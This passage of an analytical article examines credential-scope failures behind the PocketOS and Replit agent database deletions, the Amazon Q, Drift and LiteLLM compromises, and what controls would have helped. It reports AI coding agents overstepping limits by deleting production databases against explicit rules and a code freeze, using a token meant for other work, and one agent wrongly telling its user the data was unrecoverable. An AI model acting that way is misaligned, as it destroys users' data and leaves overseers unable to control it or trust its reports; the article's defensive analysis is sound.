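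When Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had done it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's ID, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but the reply is not evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes text that fits the question and the conversation, and that text may have little to do with what produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details the chatbot reported about itself.

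The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than the agent's reply suggests. It bans destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and a request to Railway isn't a git command. The deletion clearly violated the rule's purpose, but a filter enforcing its exact wording would have allowed the request.

### Whether the data came back

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Both details probably come from Crane's first post, which he wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on its old backup by then, so the 30 hours were his wait for an answer, not the length of the outage.

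Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Reports of permanent loss are out of date, although the disruption that weekend was real. Abdelwahab says the API call made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't say whether Railway used those backups or the off-site copies to recover the data.

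Another customer had lost a production database in the same way eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On 13 April, antjanlaban deleted one through the API, and it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions in the dashboard. The thread ends without a recovery. antjanlaban doesn't mention an agent, so the missing recovery period was probably a risk for people using the API too.

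### How a staging task could reach production

LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reports that staging and production shared the deleted volume. The only apparent basis is the agent's own explanation. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* says each environment has its own databases and volumes, with separate data.

A single Railway volume ID may cover several environments. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood on 14 April, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in one environment. It lists a call that updates a single instance, but the only deletion call it lists removes the whole volume. In the forum thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a user says that creating a volume without naming an environment used to create an instance in every environment. According to a reply to damienen in *Volume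 Limit Counting Issue*, Railway also counts one service's volumes in different environments as a single volume when applying its limit on volumes per project.

If the PocketOS volume had an instance in each environment, one call could have deleted both, even though their data was separate. Or the agent may have used the wrong ID. The public accounts don't make clear which happened.

A staging-only token would not have protected production if the two environments shared a volume and Railway checked only that the volume belonged to staging. The call would have passed the check and deleted production's data too. To make the scope effective, Railway would have to refuse any call that also affects another environment, or let customers delete one instance of the volume at a time.

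### What Railway's tokens can restrict

Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each one is "effectively root", with unlimited access. He seems to be right about operations but wrong about environments and resources. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already listed tokens for a single team or project, as well as a personal token for everything in the user's account. In January 2026, Railway added an OAuth login for outside applications, so users no longer had to create an API key and paste it into them (Railway, 2026).

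By November 2026, Railway's *Public API* listed these types:

| Token | What it reaches | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Only the user's own permissions |
| Workspace | One workspace | None listed |
| Project | One environment in one project | None listed |
| OAuth | What the user agrees to share | The scopes the user approves |

Railway lets the user choose which workspaces or projects to share through OAuth, and scopes such as `workspace:admin` set the maximum level of access to them. To create an account token, a user selects "No workspace" in a menu. This option gives the most access, as a missing scope does, although both sound as if they give none.

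Abdelwahab says the right scope existed but the form didn't make it obvious. This is doubtful for PocketOS's purpose. If the domains belonged to the production service, the narrowest dashboard token that could manage them was a project token for the production environment. Nothing in Railway's description suggests that such a token would have been blocked from deleting a production volume. It would have protected the company's other projects and environments, but not the database the company lost.

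PocketOS may have had a partial workaround. When mariocodesforfun asked for read-only access on Railway's forum, they were told that a token should inherit its user's role in the workspace. PocketOS could have created a second user with a lower role and used that user's token, provided the role allowed domain changes but not volume deletions. Another customer in the thread asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents.

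After the deletion, Abdelwahab promised that Railway would review how it presents the choice of token. Railway now advises developers to choose the narrowest token that meets their needs. In October 2026, after an unrelated attack on its systems, it invalidated every user token (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*), which disabled any account tokens forgotten in old files. But *Public API* doesn't mention an expiry date for new tokens, so forgotten tokens that still work can accumulate again.

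### Testing the controls

The table applies each control to the request that deleted the database. It assumes that the agent couldn't find another working credential.

| Control | Effect on the deletion | What it needed from Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to domain management | Would have stopped it | Permissions for individual actions |
| Token that had expired | Would have stopped it | Expiry dates, unless PocketOS revoked the token itself |
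| Proxy that left no token in the files | Might have stopped it | Nothing |
| Wildcard check when the token was issued | Might have stopped it | A check in its token form, and a narrower token to offer |
| Check on the delete call | Would have stopped it if Railway had required a person's approval | A rule in its API |

A token limited to domains is the most direct remedy. Even if the agent had found the file and sent the same request, Railway would have refused it, however old the token was. But PocketOS couldn't create such a token from the dashboard.

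Expiry suits this case unusually well because the token had outlasted the work it was for. Suppose PocketOS changes its domains once a month and uses a new five-minute token each time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an agent that found the file at a random moment would have a 1 in 8,640 chance of the token still being valid. PocketOS could have got much the same protection without Railway's help by deleting the token after each use. This takes discipline, and Crane says he didn't know the token could delete anything.

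A proxy would have kept the token out of the file, but the agent could still have deleted the volume if the proxy attached the account-wide token to any request for Railway. Because Railway's API receives every command at one address, the proxy would have had to read the body of each request and allow only the domain commands. PocketOS could have set this up itself, but it would have had to keep the list of commands up to date.

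Railway also runs a Model Context Protocol server for agents. Abdelwahab says it uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk, and offers a fixed set of tools, so an agent can't go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool or bypass the server with an old token on the same machine.

Checking for wildcards when tokens are issued might not have blocked the account token. A search for asterisks would probably have let it through. The subset test would have refused it, but only if PocketOS had sent the token through its own policy engine. A person created the token on Railway's website, where PocketOS's rules didn't apply. Railway could have run the subset test in its token creation form and refused an account-wide token for domain work. But it had no suitable alternative to offer, and the customer might have asked for an exception.

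A check on the delete call would have prevented the deletion even with the account token. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Asking the caller to type "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, because an agent can do that too. But scripts also use the API to remove volumes, and many run when nobody is available to confirm. Railway could require confirmation only for volumes that a production service is using, so that scripts could still remove test volumes.

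Cursor could also have checked the command before running it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. Either the guardrails weren't active or they didn't detect the deletion. Detecting it would have required identifying a destructive Railway command inside an ordinary web request.

### The 48-hour delay

Railway chose to delay deletions rather than require confirmation. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab says the company also delayed deleting the backups.

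Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with this delay he would have had almost 48 hours to restore the volume. The rental firms might have had their bookings back on Friday.

A two-day delay before permanent deletion can still be too short. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is permanently erased on Sunday afternoon, before many companies are back at work. PocketOS noticed its data was missing because its product stopped working, but a company might not miss an archive or a monthly billing database for weeks.

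The delay also doesn't replace an independent copy. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. To protect against losing the volume itself, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents. PocketOS could have stored one with another provider, where no Railway token could have reached it.

### Replit and the code freeze

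In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted a production database without having to look for a credential. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was building an application with the agent and posting about it, and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. By his account, the agent ran a destructive database command anyway and erased records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

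The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. The agent was wrong about something he could easily check, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own motives.

Replit had given this agent access to the database for its normal work, and the development and production versions of the application weren't separated. A shorter token lifetime would have made little difference, because a proxy would have kept issuing new tokens for as long as the agent was developing the application.

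If the development and production databases had been separate, the same command would have erased test data instead. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating the two automatically. He also announced work on staging environments and on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

Separating development from production also has limits. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the token covered production as well. Changes to a database's structure also have to move from development to production, and a change that removes a table from the test database can remove it from the live one. Someone therefore has to check that step even when the agent has no direct access to production.

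Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model. A policy engine could have enforced it by lowering the task ceiling to read-only during the freeze, so that the proxy issued no tokens that allowed changes. Token lifetime would then have mattered, because tokens issued before the freeze would have worked until they expired. With five-minute tokens, the freeze would have taken full effect within five minutes.

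### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored its backups, and he leaves the model's share of the blame for a later article. The case against the model is that it took a drastic step nobody had asked for, using a token meant for something else, instead of stopping to ask. Crane stresses that he was using Anthropic's flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. He concludes that rules in a prompt are only advisory, so the API and its tokens have to enforce them.

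Crane complains that Cursor advertised safeguards that didn't work. He cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

Others blame the customer. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane's account contradicts this. He says the agent was working on a task in staging but could read a file containing a token that worked on production. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane has a fair excuse for the token, because even Railway admits its form was unclear. His excuse for the backups is weaker, because Railway's documentation warned that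 deleting the volume would also delete them, though he says the warning was hard to find.

Railway accepts part of the blame for the token form. Abdelwahab also says that the agent bypassed Railway's safeguards by using a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API. This defence is weak because, ten days before the incident, Railway's documentation presented the call as the way to delete a volume and didn't describe it as old. Railway had also offered a 48-hour undo for deleted volumes since at least February, as Abdelwahab describes in an earlier post, but only for deletions made in the dashboard. It extended the undo to the API within a week of the PocketOS deletion.

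## One stolen credential, many organisations

The deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr each began with one company's agent and affected that company's database. A global compromise spreads further, because someone who steals one credential, or one store of credentials, can enter every system and customer account for which those credentials are valid.

Three faults can let one theft expose many organisations. A credential's scope may be too wide, so it gives access to more than its holder needs. Its lifetime may be too long, so it still works when a thief finds it. Or a company may keep too many credentials in one place, so a single break-in yields all of them, however narrow each one's scope is.

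Suppose a chat service holds one token for each of its 700 customers. Each token can read four kinds of record, although the service needs to read only one kind. The table shows what a thief gets from one break-in if the service corrects a single fault.

| Precaution | Customers exposed | Kinds of record exposed for each | How long the tokens work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 4 | Until somebody revokes them |
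| Narrow scope | 700 | 1 | Until somebody revokes them |
| Five-minute lifetime | 700 | 4 | At most 5 minutes |
| Ten separate stores | 70 | 4 | Until somebody revokes them |

The five-minute row is optimistic because a service that works for its customers around the clock usually also stores a refresh token or a permanent key for each of them. An attacker who steals the stored credentials gets those too.

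### A build token that could write

In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build configuration contained an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token". The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it. The code was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

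A token for a single repository could therefore have harmed every developer who installed the release. A syntax error, rather than any of the controls, stopped the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' environments.

AWS doesn't state what the token permitted or what it should have permitted. But a program that compiles and packages code only needs to read the repository. If that was all this build program did, a token with `"contents": "read"` would have prevented the commit, and so the incident. The attacker could still have proposed the same change, but a maintainer would have had to accept it. If the build also had to write to the repository, for example to update a version number, the project would have needed a rule that someone reviews every change before release.

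A search for asterisks would probably have missed the fault, because GitHub calls the dangerous permission `write`. The subset test would have caught it if somebody had set a read-only ceiling for the build. A shorter token lifetime would have helped less, because a commit takes seconds and an automated build needs a working token every time it runs.

### The Drift thefts

A month later, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies at once. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company, and connects to other services its customers use, including Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records.

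Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings. The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and copied some out of environment variables. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's account of these events, published in September, didn't explain how the attacker first got into GitHub.

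From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that he mainly wanted more credentials. He searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

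The usual figure of 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. A later article by The Hacker News (2025) listed 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. That count leaves out any victims that had not come forward, while the 700 may include companies from which the attacker took nothing. Okta, which sells identity software, omits "potentially" and writes that the attackers infiltrated over 700 organisations.

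### What one Drift token could do

Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare, one of the victims, don't publish the tokens' scopes, and none of them calls the tokens wildcards. But Cloudflare (2025), in its account of the breach, lists what the attacker did with its credential:

| Time (UTC) | Action in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record |
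| 13 August, 19:33 | Examined the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and requested details of up to 20 active users |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |

Cloudflare had installed Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. The chat agent may have needed to create support cases, but it's hard to see why it needed to read the text of all the existing ones. Its scope was therefore probably too wide, even if it didn't contain a wildcard.

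The cases also contained other credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys and logs into a support request. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them. The attacker had tried to use a Cloudflare customer's token on 9 August, three days before first logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from but suggests another Drift customer as one possible source. If so, the attacker was already trying to use credentials stolen from one victim against another.

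The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but these did less harm. On 9 August the attacker used them to read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, not for others at the same company.

It is less certain how long the Salesforce tokens had been valid. Okta, which sells a remedy for old tokens, writes that many were months old but cites no source. Google and Salesloft don't give the tokens' ages. Cloudflare's log shows only that the stolen credential worked for about four and a half days after its first use there.

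### What would have protected Drift's customers

Short token lifetimes would have ruled out the attacker's slow preparation but not a quick theft. A one-hour token that couldn't be renewed would have expired long before the export on 17 August. He would have had to get another from Drift's store, which he may have been able to do, since Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. He could also have worked faster. If 700 exports each took as long as Cloudflare's, they would take about 39 hours one after another, so a thief with 700 fresh one-hour tokens could finish before they expired by running about 40 exports at once.

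After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party integrations every week. The attacker first logged in about 4.5 days before the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two. A replacement in that window would have locked the attacker out before the export, unless he could also read the new secret in Drift's store.

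Narrower scope would have helped Cloudflare more. The attacker exported only support cases, so a token that couldn't read existing cases would have prevented the export and the theft of the 104 API tokens. The attacker would still have got whatever contact details the chat agent needed. The same change would have protected less data at other companies if the attacker took their account or sales records.

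Cloudflare might have stopped the attacker by setting Salesforce to accept the Drift credential only from known network addresses. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known list of addresses, and it classes both addresses he used at Cloudflare as malicious. Had Cloudflare restricted the credential to that list, Salesforce would have refused every one of his logins. This restriction has much the same effect as tying a token to a private key, but it fails if the attacker can send his requests from inside Drift's own systems, which he had already entered once.

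Some companies had no Salesforce token in the store. Sophos used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, and its Secureworks business had shut down its Drift integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts (Sophos, 2025). Removing an unused connection takes almost no effort and works even if every token in the store is permanent and unrestricted.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens three days after Cloudflare's data was exported, and told Cloudflare about the attack three days after that. The revocation covered every OAuth customer at once, because Salesloft could replace the client keys that all their tokens depended on. Customers who had used an API key to connect Drift to another service had to revoke the key themselves at that service.

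### The LiteLLM packages

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 involved two thefts, and the first made the second possible. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives a company's programs one interface to many AI providers, and it holds the company's key for each. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the first theft to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically on LiteLLM's code. They are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, and they identify three faults in their own release process:

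- Testing, scanning and publishing shared one environment.
- That environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
- The process didn't specify which version of Trivy to install.

A compromised version of Trivy ran during a scan and could read the publishing credentials. On 24 March, the attacker used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them.

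The second theft happened on the machines that installed them. The malicious code searched for environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys used to log in to servers, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled the project's own.

A gateway is a valuable target for such code because one process may hold keys for dozens of providers. Trend Micro and Hartman both draw this lesson from the attack, but the case fits it less neatly than they suggest. LiteLLM says that the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official container image, and that the image was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. Companies that ran the gateway from that image therefore kept their keys. The malicious code ran wherever someone had installed the package from PyPI,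 including on machines that received it only because another program, such as an agent framework, depended on it. It took whatever secrets were there, whether or not the machine served as a gateway.

### Where the large numbers come from

Hartman writes, without giving a source, that the campaign stole an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. The 500,000 figure resembles one in a report by the news site BleepingComputer, which Fixed Intel reproduces. Unnamed sources told the site there were about 500,000 "data exfils", many of them duplicates, and VX-Underground, a group that collects malware, gave a similar number. BleepingComputer couldn't confirm either number.

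An exfiltration here is presumably one upload of stolen data. A machine that ran the malicious package ten times could have uploaded the same keys ten times. The figure of 500,000 identities is therefore probably a misreading of an unconfirmed count of uploads. The origin of the 300 gigabytes is unclear.

A better estimate appeared in August 2026, based on a 153-gigabyte archive of data allegedly stolen in the campaign and obtained by the security firm Hudson Rock, according to CyberInsider (2026). The firm attributed 118,829 collections of secrets to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of 48 per domain. All of the collections came from machines that build and test software automatically. This is consistent with an early remark by Brett Leatherman of the FBI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, that the stolen credentials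 came from "likely thousands" of environments.

Even the count of 2,488 companies is uncertain. TeamPCP, the group that claimed the attack, also compromised Trivy and other tools, so some of those companies may never have installed LiteLLM. Hudson Rock also has a commercial interest in the result. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), which presents Hudson Rock's findings, invites companies to claim a disclosure.

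### What would have limited the LiteLLM thefts

Separating the scanner from the publishing credentials would have had the largest effect. Trivy would have had no access to those credentials, so the attacker could not have released the two packages this way, and the packages' users would have lost nothing. Trivy's other users would still have been exposed. LiteLLM is now moving its tests, scans and releases into isolated environments.

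It is also replacing its permanent PyPI credential with Trusted Publisher, a system in which PyPI gives an identified release job a short-lived credential. That would have left no permanent credential for the scanner to copy. But the short lifetime helps here only if scanning and publishing are also isolated from each other, because malicious code in a shared environment might have been able to request a fresh credential and publish with it immediately.

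Short-lived credentials would have made the credentials stolen from companies that installed the packages less valuable. A 15-minute token stolen at 10:39 would have expired at 10:54, about 25 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages. However, Trend Micro found that the malicious code also installed a backdoor that let the attacker run further commands. The attacker could have used a working backdoor to collect each new token as it arrived on the machine.

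The harm from each stolen key would have depended on its scope. A thief whose key could only send requests to one model could run up a bill and perhaps do nothing more, but a cloud administrator's key could give access to everything the company ran in that cloud.

### When the proxy is the store

LiteLLM's gateway is a proxy that attaches credentials to requests. A company that moves its agents' keys behind an authorisation proxy builds the same kind of credential store, and has to consider whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

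Suppose 50 agents each keep one key on their own machine, and each machine has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year. The company loses one key a year on average. If it moves the keys into a proxy with a 0.5% chance of a break-in, the average loss falls to a quarter of a key a year:

*50 × 2% = 1 key*

*50 × 0.5% = 0.25 keys*

The proxy reduces the average loss as long as it is harder to break into than an ordinary machine. But if somebody breaks in, the company loses all 50 keys at once and may not survive, though it could have absorbed the same losses one key at a time.

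Hartman separates the policy engine from the minting component, which makes the worst case less likely because code like the malicious LiteLLM versions would find keys only in the minting component. He also recommends restricting that component's outbound network connections, which would have stopped the LiteLLM code from sending what it stole to an unfamiliar address. An attacker who controlled the component could still ask the vault for credentials that nobody had requested. To prevent that, the vault would have to check for a signed decision before releasing each credential.

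The danger is greatest when one firm runs the proxy for many others. Hartman describes such a hosted service and requires it to isolate each customer's policy engine and vault from the rest. Separate credentials alone aren't enough. Drift's tokens were specific to each customer, but an attacker who had entered one AWS environment could collect them in bulk. If each of 700 customers had its own vault and minting component, a break-in at one would expose only that customer. The provider's administrators would still need to manage all 700, but a permanent credential that opened every vault would recreate the original problem. They could instead request access to one vault at a time, for a few minutes, under the same rules as an agent.

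Hartman also suggests placing decoy credentials in the vault. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Salesloft could have added a token for an invented customer to Drift's store. If the attacker had tried that token on 8 August and Salesloft had revoked the real tokens the same day, he would have lost his access four days before he first logged in at Cloudflare.
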